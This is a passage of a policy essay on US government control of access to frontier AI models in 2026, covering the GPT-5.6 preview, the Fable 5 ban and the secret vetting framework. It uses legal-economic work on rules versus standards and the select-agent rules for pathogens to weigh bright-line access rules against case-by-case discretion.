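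OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said it should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from groups such as cyber defenders. For the next two weeks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said the company had made many changes during the talks. The wide release followed on July 9. No published criterion determined when the preview would end, so OpenAI had to keep talking until officials were satisfied.

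### "De facto licensing"

Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported, from a source familiar with the situation, that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the order's clause on licensing and called the tests and meetings voluntary. The White House repeated in mid-July that it did not approve releases, after CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models.

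In a June 30 post quoted by GovConWire, Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement and the White House denial can both be accurate, because Fable 5 was under a formal license requirement and GPT-5.6 was not. Commerce had to lift that requirement before foreigners could use Fable 5. Nothing in the executive order would have made an immediate public release of GPT-5.6 unlawful.

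Critics on the left and right think this legal difference matters little. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that it created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and considered the events of June proof. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reached the same conclusion in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Conner also argues that a company that has watched Commerce shut down a competitor's models will not treat the next request as optional.

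The best evidence for this comes from an administration official, who told Axios that the export-control letter followed Anthropic's failure to pause its release when asked. Two weeks later OpenAI received a similar request and complied. However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the government on GPT-5.6 since before the Anthropic ban, and OpenAI said that cooperating was the quickest route to a broad release. Two cases are too few to distinguish fear from ordinary cooperation. But in both, a finished model stayed off the general market until officials were satisfied, which is the main effect of a license requirement.

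The term "licensing" makes the arrangement sound clearer than it was. Applicants for a license can usually find out what they have to show and which office will decide, but OpenAI dealt with two White House offices, two cabinet secretaries and a testing center.

Conner and Anthropic both accept that the government should have power over dangerous models, but they object to how officials decide to use it. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress should give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. On the night it switched off its models, Anthropic wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a process set out in statute, and that the June 12 directive had not followed one.

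### The unpublished framework

Publishing the voluntary framework could have addressed much of this complaint. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. The executive order makes the benchmark classified, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

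Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day, and people briefed on the meetings described the framework to Axios. According to *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model must be closed-source (the developer does not release it for others to download and run), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose a national security risk. The first condition is a bright-line rule that anyone can check, but the other two are standards that the framework does not clearly define. "State-of-the-art" is also relative, so a model might meet that condition in March and fail it in September because competitors had improved. It is unclear how this definition fits with the one in the order, which depends on a threshold of cyber capability.

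*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exclusion of open models. The exclusion makes coverage easy for their developers to predict, but it also makes the framework under-inclusive. An attacker who downloads an open model can run it where the developer can't monitor it, so a highly capable open model could be at least as dangerous as a closed one. The government would have trouble restricting such a model after its release, which is a reason to review it beforehand.

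The framework is more specific about how the government handles the models it reviews. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Decision-making is looser, with various administration officials involved in the review instead of one office. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. This makes the tests more realistic, but a developer learns whether its model is covered only after paying for most of the work.

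Pressure to publish the framework grew in September, when a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the text. Stan observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the companies that had read it were mostly large, and that open-source developers largely had not seen it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in Lawfare. On December 3 the administration and company leaders set deadlines under a separate, nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

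### Who counts as a trusted partner

The trusted-partner list is the clearest case of discretion without a published test. In August, Axios' sources could not tell which organizations would qualify, or whether any foreign government could, although observers had expected the framework to settle who belonged on the list. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration did not understand the program. A company that wanted a place had no published conditions to meet, so its best approach was probably to find an official willing to talk to it.

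Conner warns of a hypothetical case in which the administration could declare the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, refuse the Democratic National Committee, and keep both decisions secret. Nobody has reported anything like this, but the order would not prevent it, because it sets no qualifying condition that both committees could meet and does not require the administration to disclose the list of trusted partners.

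Allied governments faced the same uncertainty. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that by late September the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute did, "because they're American companies". If the institute counts as a trusted partner, this sequence matches the executive order, which gives the US government up to 30 days before partners get access. Otherwise, the order sets no deadline for giving the institute the models.

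## When a rule costs less than a standard

The executive order does not define "trusted partner," which saved its drafters from having to decide whether a regional hospital or a foreign ministry should qualify. Officials must instead decide each time such an organization asks for access, and the organization must guess the answer before deciding whether to ask. Legal economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s. Their basic finding is that a rule is worth the cost of writing it if people use it often enough. That threshold depends on which costs are counted, and with dangerous AI models the largest cost is also the hardest to estimate.

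### Kaplow's three steps

Kaplow's 1992 analysis begins with the cost of writing the law. A standard, such as a ban on "hazardous substances", usually costs less to write than a rule that lists the substances, because the list requires studying each one first.

Second, a standard costs more to use. Under the standard, a factory owner who wants to know whether a solvent is hazardous has to pay an expert, and if the case goes to court, the judge has to hear experts too. With a list, both can look it up. The cost of experts recurs each time someone has to interpret the standard, so if thousands of dry cleaners use the same solvent in much the same way, it makes sense to study it once and list it. If only one factory uses it, a study in advance may be a waste, because the question may never come up.

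Far more people consult a law than appear before a judge. A count of the security firms that consult an access program's conditions should therefore include those that read them and decide not to apply, as well as those that apply.

Kaplow's third step concerns behavior. When legal advice is expensive, some people guess what the law requires, and may take too little care or more than it demands. People who can find out cheaply what a rule requires are more likely to do it. If an access program requires a physical security key, the five library maintainers from the earlier example can buy keys before they apply. If it requires "adequate security", they might need a consultant to tell them what that means, and may reasonably decide that five volunteers can't afford one. The rule would make their accounts safer even if reviewers made the same decisions under the rule as under the standard.

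In this comparison, Kaplow gives the rule and the standard the same content, so that only the timing differs. But drafters often write a crude rule because a detailed one would cost too much, so a practical comparison also has to include the errors a crude rule causes.

A standard can also take less work to apply over time. Once a court has decided that a solvent is hazardous, the next factory owner can rely on the decision, and the standard has become a rule for that solvent. This only works if outsiders can learn what the court decided and why. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to explain a refusal, so the next applicant can't learn from past decisions, although the companies' reviewers can.

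### Earlier work on precision

Kaplow built on Ehrlich and Richard Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), which treated the precision of laws as a matter of minimizing total cost. More precise laws cost more to draft, partly because the drafters have to agree on the details, but they are easier to follow and make disputes cheaper. On this analysis, lawmakers should keep adding detail until the next piece costs more than it saves. Kaplow refined this approach by separating how much detail a law has from when it gets that detail.

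In 1983, the law professor Colin Diver applied the economic approach to government agencies in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, which split precision into three qualities. A text is transparent if its readers all give its words the same meaning, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the outcomes its author wants.

Diver used the retirement of airline pilots as an example. Suppose regulators want pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of replacing them. The regulators could ban pilots from flying after they turn 60. This rule is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets some unfit pilots of 55 keep flying. They could instead ban anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", which sounds close to their aim but leaves a lot of room for disagreement.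 Or they could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, which might sort pilots accurately but would be tedious to use.

Diver warns against judging such texts by how they look. The phrase "unreasonable risk" is short, but anyone who applies it seriously may have to investigate everything in the tables. Adding a list of factors to a standard doesn't help much unless the list gives their weights. OpenAI's criteria for Daybreak are unweighted, so an applicant cannot tell how much benefit makes up for a given risk.

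Diver also suggested a way to measure the three qualities, though it would be expensive and only approximate. Researchers could ask a sample of readers to apply the text to hypothetical cases. Agreement among the readers would measure transparency, the time or money they spent would measure accessibility, and agreement with the author's intended answers would measure congruence. An AI company could run this test on its reviewers with a hundred invented applications before it opened a program. It would at least learn how much a decision depends on which reviewer handles the application.

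### The break-even point

The comparison of costs comes down to a short formula. A rule is cheaper than a standard when

***D* < *n* × (*A* + *R* + *E*)**

Here *D* is the extra cost of drafting the rule, and *n* is the number of applications it will govern before it goes out of date, which may happen quickly when AI capabilities change. The terms in brackets are the rule's savings per application: *A* for applicants, *R* for reviewers, and *E* for errors, whether harmful admissions or harmful refusals. If the rule causes costlier errors than the standard, *E* is negative.

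As a hypothetical example, suppose an eligibility rule costs $2 million more to draft than a standard because the drafters have to study which credentials and security measures matter. The rule then saves $2,000 per application, $1,200 in the applicant's preparation and $800 in the reviewer's time. If errors under the rule and the standard are equally costly, the rule breaks even at 1,000 applications.

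If the rule fits its purpose less well and its errors cost $1,500 more per application, the net saving falls to $500 and the program needs 4,000 applications to break even. If the extra errors cost $2,500, as in the table's other case, they cost more than the rule saves, and the program never breaks even.

| Applications | Rule's net benefit with no extra errors | With $1,500 more in errors per application | With $2,500 more in errors per application |
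|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −$1.9 million | −$1.975 million | −$2.025 million |
| 1,000 | $0 | −$1.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| 4,000 | $6 million | $0 | −$4 million |
| 50,000 | $98 million | $23 million | −$27 million |

A program with 50 partners, about the size of Project Glasswing at its launch, is too small for this rule, which would cost $2 million to draft and save only $100,000 even with no extra errors. A program with 50,000 applicants could save many times the drafting cost, but a bad rule would also make more errors in a program that large. In the last column, the rule loses money on each application, so more applications only increase the loss.

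The small program could still use rules that are easier to write. Requiring a security key takes a few minutes to write, so the rule might make up that time with the first few partners. A definition of "critical infrastructure" that works in 15 countries might never make up the time spent writing it. The formula therefore works better for individual clauses than for whole programs. It helps explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules mainly cover identity and account security.

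The people who draft the text may not bear all of these costs. In the example, a company that counts only its own reviewers' time saves $800 per application by using a rule, so the rule breaks even at 2,500 applications rather than 1,000. With 2,000 applicants, the company would choose the standard, although the rule would be cheaper for everyone combined. Diver names this kind of gap between private and social preferences as one of the two most likely causes of badly drafted regulations, the other being poor information.

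A classified rule, too, leaves only the reviewers' $800 in savings, because applicants who cannot read the rule save nothing. It also removes the benefit in Kaplow's third step.

### The sum in practice

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, made similar comparisons for real programs in guidelines from the same project as Diver's article. It considered the costs of making a rule, applying it, misapplying it, and failing to get people to comply. It mostly judged these costs qualitatively, so its conclusions are informed opinions.

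Two of its examples match the formula well. In 1980, 1.2 million people applied for Social Security disability benefits, and officials in many state offices made the first decisions. The Social Security Administration had adopted a grid that used physical capability, age, education and work experience to predict whether a person could work. The Conference thought the grid was worth its cost. For bank charters, by contrast, one central office handled a few applications informally, and the danger that a new bank would fail depended on local markets and the economy. A precise rule would have been expensive to write and would probably have led to costly mistakes, so the Conference accepted broad discretion.

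A rule doesn't always deliver the expected saving. In 1977 the Labor Department rewrote its rules for employers who wanted to hire foreign workers, describing in great detail how they first had to look for American ones. Officials then spent more time on each case, partly because the new rules were so complex and partly because the test itself had changed. Employers complained, and the department revised the rules three years later. In the formula, *R* was negative for the agency, which then had to incur part of *D* again.

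The Parole Board adopted guidelines in 1971 that gave a range of prison time for each combination of offense and risk of reoffending. Decisions probably became more consistent, but the board did not save work. Applying was easy and could win prisoners their freedom, so nearly all of them applied, even when they had little chance under the guidelines. An access program could have the same problem. If an application takes ten minutes and a restricted model is worth millions to a security firm, clear conditions will not deter many hopeless applicants. Anthropic's credential requirements might deter more of them, because getting a testing accreditation takes much longer than filling in a form.

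Sometimes the savings go mainly to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission used to review individual resales of unregistered securities and tell sellers by letter whether it would take action. It replaced the letters with five objective criteria and guaranteed an exemption to sellers who met them. The Conference thought that the agency may have saved little, because the letters had been cheap to produce, but that sellers probably saved more in legal fees. An agency that considered only its own budget might therefore have seen little reason to make the change.

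### Learning from what applicants do first

Kaplow's analysis assumes that lawmakers can gather information at a cost before people act, or adjudicators can do so afterwards. But lawmakers cannot gather some information in advance, because only the applicants have it. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, studied a regulator who does not know how much a precaution would cost each firm. Their example is the capital that banks hold against losses, but the model covers any minimum level of care.

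Applied to AI, suppose a company wants to decide whether all users of a restricted model must run it on isolated computers. Isolation at one firm is worth $500,000 to everyone else, because it makes theft of the firm's access less likely. It costs some firms $100,000 and others $1 million. Ideally only the first group would do it, but the company must set one requirement for everybody, and it has no idea how many firms are in each group. Any share is equally likely. (The dollar amounts scale up the paper's own numbers, and the setting is invented.)

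If the company writes a rule, it has to decide now whether to require isolation. On average, it expects half the firms to have low costs, so isolation would cost an average of $550,000 and bring a benefit of $500,000. The best rule is therefore to require nothing, for a net benefit of zero. The company would need to expect at least 56% of firms to have low costs before a strict rule was better than no requirement.

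With a standard such as "protect the model adequately", firms act before they know the exact requirement. A firm with low costs has some reason to think that others resemble it, so it expects a strict requirement and isolates its computers. A firm with high costs expects a lenient requirement and waits. If more than 55% of firms have isolated their computers, the company then requires every firm to do so. Otherwise it requires nothing. There are always some firms that guessed wrong, and each pays $50,000 to change course, plus the cost of isolation if it now has to isolate. Even after these payments, the average benefit per firm is about $76,000 under the standard, compared with zero under the best rule.

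The standard is more valuable when the company is more uncertain about the share of low-cost firms. If that share is more likely to be near a half than near zero or one, the gain falls to about $46,000, because the company has less to learn. High adjustment costs also reduce the gain. In this example, once changing course costs more than $100,000, the firms in a large group all start with the same action, so the company learns nothing.

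A single large firm behaves differently because it knows its own action will influence the requirement. Suppose changing its systems later would cost the firm more than $400,000 on top of the cost of isolation itself. Even if isolation is cheap for this firm, the benefit of isolation exceeds its cost by only $400,000, so forcing the change would do more harm than good. The firm can therefore do nothing and count on the regulator to give in. A rule issued beforehand would prevent this, as long as the regulator enforces it.

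Moderate adjustment costs can favor the standard even with one firm. If switching later costs $200,000, the firm may isolate its computers at the start because it fears the regulator will order it to. The regulator can then set a lenient requirement. A high-cost firm will pay $200,000 to undo the isolation and avoid a $1 million expense, while a low-cost firm will leave its computers isolated because undoing it costs more than it saves. Each type of firm does what the regulator wanted, and the regulator doesn't need to learn the firm's costs.

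These results favor standards more than they may appear to, because Kotowski and colleagues compare the best rule with the best outcome a standard can produce. A real regulator may not get that outcome. With the same numbers, every firm could also wait, in which case the regulator learns nothing and the standard has no advantage over the rule.

The model fits access programs with many applicants better than negotiations with a few frontier developers. Thousands of security firms would each have little influence over the final requirement, so their early choices could be honest evidence of which precautions are affordable. OpenAI or Anthropic, by contrast, knows that officials are watching its AI model. Developers can also face large adjustment costs. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks after the June 12 directive, but its customers could not use Fable 5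 in the meantime.

Kotowski and colleagues suggest that combining rules and standards may work better than using either alone. A rule would first set a minimum, and a standard would fill in the rest after the regulator has seen what firms do. They also assume that the regulator knows how much the precaution benefits others. If the precaution is isolating computers, the regulator would need to know how likely a theft is and how much damage the thief would do, and nobody has good figures for either.

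### Rare and very large harms

The formula treats errors as an average cost per application. That works for disability benefits, where officials make many mistakes of moderate size. The Administrative Conference of the United States accepted the grid's errors partly because the people it misclassified were close to the line between able and unable to work. But an access rule could misclassify someone who is not a borderline case, such as a criminal with a genuine testing certificate, because certificates don't measure what makes the person dangerous.

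Suppose one wrongly admitted attacker would cause $1 billion of damage. If using a rule instead of a standard raises the chance of admitting such a person by 1 in 100,000 per application, it adds $10,000 to the expected cost of each application, five times the $2,000 it saves in the earlier example. An equal reduction in that chance would increase the rule's advantage to $12,000. The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends on a difference that no access program could detect. Even 1,000 admissions without an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times as large as that difference.

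Severe harm does not by itself favor a rule or a standard. A failed bank and a crashed airliner are both disasters, but the Conference accepted discretion for bank charters and a bright-line rule for pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration knew that its age limit would ground many fit pilots, but kept it because no medical test could reliably identify which older pilots were still fit, so individual reviews would not have prevented many accidents. It also considered early retirement much less harmful than a crash. Officials reviewing bank charters could at least examine the local market and the applicant's plans.

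The choice between a rule and a standard for access to AI models therefore depends mainly on whether individual review finds dangerous applicants that a rule would miss. Reviewers can investigate an organization's history and security, but they have little direct evidence of what its staff intend. If their judgments about intent are barely better than chance, a standard costs more without making anyone safer. Whoever writes an access rule also cannot simply err on the side of refusal, as the aviation regulators did. Airlines could train new pilots to replace those they lost at 60, but if the five maintainers cannot use the model, nobody else may be looking for the flaws in their library.

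### Dishonest deciders and unlike cases

The basic analysis also assumes that the decision-maker wants the right outcome. Kotowski and colleagues state that their regulator weighs everyone's costs and benefits and applies both forms without mistakes or bias. An AI company may prefer applicants who are also large customers, and an official may prefer political allies. Either bias adds to the standard's error costs. Applicants also spend money on persuading the decision-maker, as organizations did when they lobbied Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Much of that money affects who gets in without improving the choice, so it belongs in the formula as a cost of the standard. Interested parties can also lobby the people who write a rule, but once the rule is in force they have less to gain from lobbying the people who apply it.

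Finally, the formula applies only to cases similar enough for one clause to cover. Of 50,000 applications, perhaps 45,000 come from researchers who want to scan their own code, and one clause could cover them all. The other 5,000 might fall into 500 types with ten applications each. If a clause for one of those types saves $2,000 per application, it is worth writing only if it costs less than $20,000.

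Coverage decisions are the rarest, because companies release only a few frontier models each year. A rule could still cost less than a standard despite the low volume, because each decision is worth far more to the developer than an eligibility decision is to most applicants. If ten models come up for review while a $2 million coverage rule is in force, the rule has to save $200,000 per model to break even. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington for two weeks while GPT-5.6 stayed off the general market, and a delay of that length probably cost it much more than $200,000. A published rule that let developers know the result before they finished training could therefore pay for itself with very few models, if its drafters could find a test that identifies the dangerous ones.

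## The case for bright-line rules

The cost comparison treats a biased decision-maker as one more source of error. Some defenders of rules see bias as the main problem. They would accept a rule that decides some cases badly if it took power away from the people who grant access. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Access to the strongest AI models gives whoever has it a large advantage over those who don't.
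2. Anyone who grants that access case by case can use it to reward friends and punish critics.
3. A rule fixed in advance limits this power, even though it decides some cases badly.
4. The badly decided cases do less harm than the power would.
5. Access should therefore follow a rule fixed in advance.

Two American lawyers developed the theory behind this argument in their writing about judges and police officers, long before anyone had to limit access to AI models.

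### Schauer on rules and power

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended rules as "devices for the allocation of power" in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), and summarized the argument in the article *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). One of his examples is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. An official who lets a careful fifteen-year-old drive treats the age as a rule of thumb. For Schauer, the age limit is a rule only if officials have a reason to refuse her even though she would drive safely.

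Schauer defends following a rule even when it gives the wrong answer, because officials who may make exceptions will sometimes make the wrong ones. He compares a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions with one that produces ten. Someone who abandons the better procedure after seeing one of its six mistakes is reasoning like a gambler who throws a double six and concludes that twelve is more likely than seven. Refusing access to the five library maintainers could be such a mistake. That refusal is easy to describe and hard to defend, whereas an official's unwise exception for a well-connected contractor might never come to light.

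Schauer's other argument is about authority and doesn't depend on counting mistakes. He imagines a police officer who is sure that wiretapping a suspect without a court order would prevent serious crimes and harm nobody. Even if the officer is right, Schauer would deny the officer the authority to do it, because changing the rule is somebody else's job.

Schauer thinks rules have little or no role where the same decision-maker writes and applies them. Anthropic does both for its Cyber Verification Program, so even precise conditions barely limit its power. For rules to constrain an AI company, someone else would have to write or at least enforce them.

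An official who is certain that an exception is right may have good reason to make it, and Schauer accepts that the system's designer may have equally good reason to forbid it. People dislike punishing someone whose disobedience turned out well, so he suggests punishing only exceptions that turn out badly, and punishing those severely. A reviewer who admitted an ineligible security firm would then face no penalty if the firm did good work and a ruinous one if it sold its access, so most reviewers would make an exception only when they were very sure.

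Schauer thinks that whether rules are better than discretion depends on the officials, the institution and the period, and he suspects that people may overestimate how often governments err. His test is to imagine the discretion in the hands of the officials who will probably have it. Someone who trusts Anthropic's judgment should therefore ask whether every company that builds a frontier model, and every future commerce secretary, should have the same discretion.

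### Scalia on binding oneself

Antonin Scalia, then a US Supreme Court justice, was more concerned with how judges could restrain themselves. In *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), he conceded that every rule fits a few cases badly, but thought judges overrated the perfect answer in each case. He observed that children will accept a ban on television but not a sibling being allowed to watch. A security firm might likewise accept that no firm of its size can get access to a model, but be furious if a rival of the same size gets it.

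Scalia also thought that judges bind themselves by announcing general rules: "Only by announcing rules do we hedge ourselves in." Judges who weigh everything "on balance," he thought, can decide the next case the other way without anyone being able to prove the inconsistency.

A rule can protect the decision-maker too. Scalia pointed out that a judge who has to free a hated criminal will find it easier to cite a firm rule than to explain that, on balance, the trial was unfair. An official whose superior wants a donor's company to get access could similarly answer that the company doesn't meet the conditions. Under a standard, the official would have to argue about the company's merits with someone who controls their career.

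Scalia relied heavily on predictability and recalled that the emperor Nero was said to post his edicts high on columns, where people could hardly read them. A developer facing a classified benchmark is in a similar position. Schauer considered the arguments from predictability overstated and made little use of them. He also rejected Scalia's hostility to judge-made law, because judges may sometimes need to revise a rule whose results have become intolerable. Even Scalia accepted personal judgment where nobody can draft a workable general rule, and the case for standards depends on how common those situations are.

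### What critics asked for in 2026

Critics of the US government's access decisions objected to the same power that Schauer and Scalia wanted to limit. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) described "an ad hoc licensing regime" in which companies are nominally free to release a model but have to meet secret standards. The government was also open to influence. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House had invited the leaders of five AI companies to a ceremony in May for the signing of an executive order on AI, but a few last-minute calls stopped the signing.

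Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* alleged that the June ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a way to hurt Anthropic, which the administration disliked. The two had been feuding for almost a year, since Anthropic tried to limit the military's use of Claude. The feud gave the administration a motive but doesn't prove the allegation, and the government lifted the ban after 18 days and also held back a model from OpenAI. But the argument for bright-line rules requires only that officials could have punished Anthropic this way, and nothing in the published rules would have stopped them.

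But most of these critics did not ask for bright lines. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged the ban by whether people could know the law beforehand and adjust to it, and whether officials had clear authority. It added that the government should treat like cases alike, so if cyber capability was the reason for the ban, other companies with capable models should have received letters too. A published standard could meet all these demands if officials applied it consistently. The left-right coalition that Stan described wanted to read the White House framework, but publishing it would not by itself set a numerical threshold for "state-of-the-art capabilities."

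Even the phrase "rules-based" can refer to a procedure. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called for "a rules-based approach to controlling AI deployment". ARI wanted a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting a model if its developer violates clear standards or if the model poses "substantial risks to public safety". The second test is a discretionary standard. But ARI also wanted the government to set mandatory requirements, with penalties that don't depend on "political whims". Two days before the June ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A mandatory test becomes a bright-line rule only when someone sets a failing score.

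A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be based on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. It could settle which AI models to restrict, but not who may use them.

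### How US law restricts access to pathogens

The United States already has a partly rule-based system for deciding who may handle "select agents", which are dangerous germs and toxins such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus.

Whether an agent is covered depends on a public list. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the health secretary decides what goes on it after considering how contagious an agent is, what it does to people, whether treatments exist, and anything else the secretary finds appropriate. The secretary has to use a lot of judgment, but does so before a laboratory asks for a sample, so the laboratory only has to look up the name. The secretary must review the list every two years. After one such review, HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) dropped some agents and put the most dangerous in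 a new "Tier 1" with stricter security.

For eligibility, section 175b of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines nine categories of "restricted persons". They include:

- anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives and unlawful drug users
- people with a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces
- citizens of countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents

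A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent can go to prison for up to ten years. Under a similar list of restricted persons for AI models, the two foreign library maintainers would be ineligible only if they came from a designated country and were not permanent residents, whereas the June ban excluded every foreign national.

FBI analysts check each applicant for access to select agents and toxins against criminal, immigration, military and other records. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) warns that a researcher who has used marijuana in the past year can be ineligible, even in a state where it is legal. Marijuana use is a poor test for a bioterrorist, but officials can't excuse it in a famous scientist and penalize it in an unpopular one, because the federal regulation *Restricting access to select agents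 and toxins; security risk assessments* (eCFR) says a restricted person's access "will be denied".

By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 people restricted, or about 0.6% of assessments. Approvals last at most three years, so many assessments were renewals and the share of people refused was probably higher. A government can therefore run such a list for decades, but these figures don't measure how many attackers it stopped, because dangerous people may never have applied.

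The system still relies on judgment in several places. The laboratory decides who has a "legitimate need" for the agent. Officials may refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorist links or of being a foreign agent. They may also refuse anyone if it is "necessary to protect public health and safety". That standard is nearly as open as an AI company's sole discretion, although the applicant can appeal. For Tier 1 agents, laboratories must also assess whether each person is suitable, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* does not prescribe specific forms for documenting this. The nine categories would not exclude a scientist who has a clean record but bad intentions.

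The bright line therefore requires officials to refuse anyone in the nine categories, but it doesn't require them to grant access to everyone else. They could still punish a qualified person by refusing access, even though they can't do favors for disqualified people.

### What a rule for AI access would contain

A rule for restricted AI models could work in both directions. This version is invented, and the numbers are only illustrations:

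1. A developer must restrict any model that completes at least 70 of the 100 tasks in the government's published hacking test. An independent laboratory runs the test and publishes the score.
2. The developer must admit every applicant that proves its identity, protects each account with a security key, and either operates systems in a listed sector or maintains a library that at least 10,000 other projects include.
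3. The developer must refuse any applicant that would give access to someone with a conviction for computer crime in the past ten years, even if the applicant meets the conditions for admission.
4. The developer must answer within 14 days. If it doesn't, a government agency must apply the same conditions within another seven.
5. Each approval lasts one year. The 70-task line also expires after a year unless the government publishes a new one.

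Because of the word "must", these conditions guarantee approval to any applicant who meets them, unlike Anthropic's list for Red Team Access. The five maintainers could therefore buy their security keys and be confident of getting access.

With a public score, a developer can test its own model during training, but can also more easily keep the model just below the line. Without a deadline, an official can refuse an applicant by doing nothing. Automatic admission after 14 days would be simpler, but it could let in a criminal if the company was too busy to review the application in time. Under the pathogen rules, people have no access until the government decides, so any delay hurts the applicant.

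The expiry dates are needed because an approved firm may hire new staff or neglect its security, and the line itself may become outdated. Section 175b, for example, originally tied the crime to a list in one subsection of the federal regulations, as a U.S. House of Representatives report explains. Congress had to rewrite the reference in 2002, 2004 and 2019. A statute that named one hacking benchmark could need rewriting much sooner.

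### Who draws the line

Somebody still has to choose the threshold of 70 tasks. If one company's model completes 72 and its rival's completes 68, that choice restricts only the first. Conditions on who can use a model can also favor particular firms. Large security vendors benefit from a minimum of 1,000 staff, or from a required accreditation that few small firms can afford.

Defenders of rules can accept that rules give power over access to whoever drafts them, but argue that this power is harder to abuse than case-by-case discretion. A drafter who lowers the staff minimum to admit a donor's company also admits its competitors of the same size, and rivals can read the draft and object. Case-by-case selection has also put small firms at a disadvantage. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often included major business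 customers when they chose who got new models.

This reply works well for eligibility, because drafters can't foresee most of the thousands of firms that will apply. But there are so few frontier developers that nearly any line on coverage will help or hurt a company the drafters could name, so the reply works badly there. Drafters could reduce this problem by setting the line before anyone knows how the next models will score. An annual expiry date makes the problem worse, because every company can lobby again each year.

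The June ban is a harder case, because it was a bright-line rule and still looked arbitrary. It bound Anthropic and its users but not the Commerce Department, which could impose and withdraw the ban whenever it chose. Schauer would say that a rule an institution can set aside at will is not a rule for that institution. The argument from power therefore supports only rules that bind the people who hold the power. For the Commerce Department, that probably means a statute and a court that can enforce it.

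The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the bad cases are worth accepting. Schauer's six mistakes are better than ten only if the mistakes are about equally harmful, and he accepts that the comparison has to include the size of the harm. Suppose an intelligence agency has good reason to suspect that an applicant works for a foreign government, but not enough evidence to charge anyone. The hypothetical rule would admit the applicant. A clause could allow refusal on suspicion, but officials could then use suspicion as an excuse to refuse a company they disliked. Congress faced the same choice over access to pathogens, and it let officials refuse applicants on suspicion but gave those applicants a right to a review.

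## The case for discretionary standards

An official who refuses the suspected foreign agent, although the applicant meets every published condition, is using discretion as its defenders recommend. They think such cases are common with AI models, for these reasons:

1. How dangerous it is to give someone a model depends on the model, its safeguards, the user and the user's purpose, all taken together.
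2. No short list of easily checked facts captures that combination.
3. Some wrong admissions cannot be undone, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread.
4. A competent decision-maker who considers the whole case will make fewer serious mistakes than one who applies a list.
5. Access decisions should therefore follow a standard, applied by a competent decision-maker.

### What a checklist leaves out

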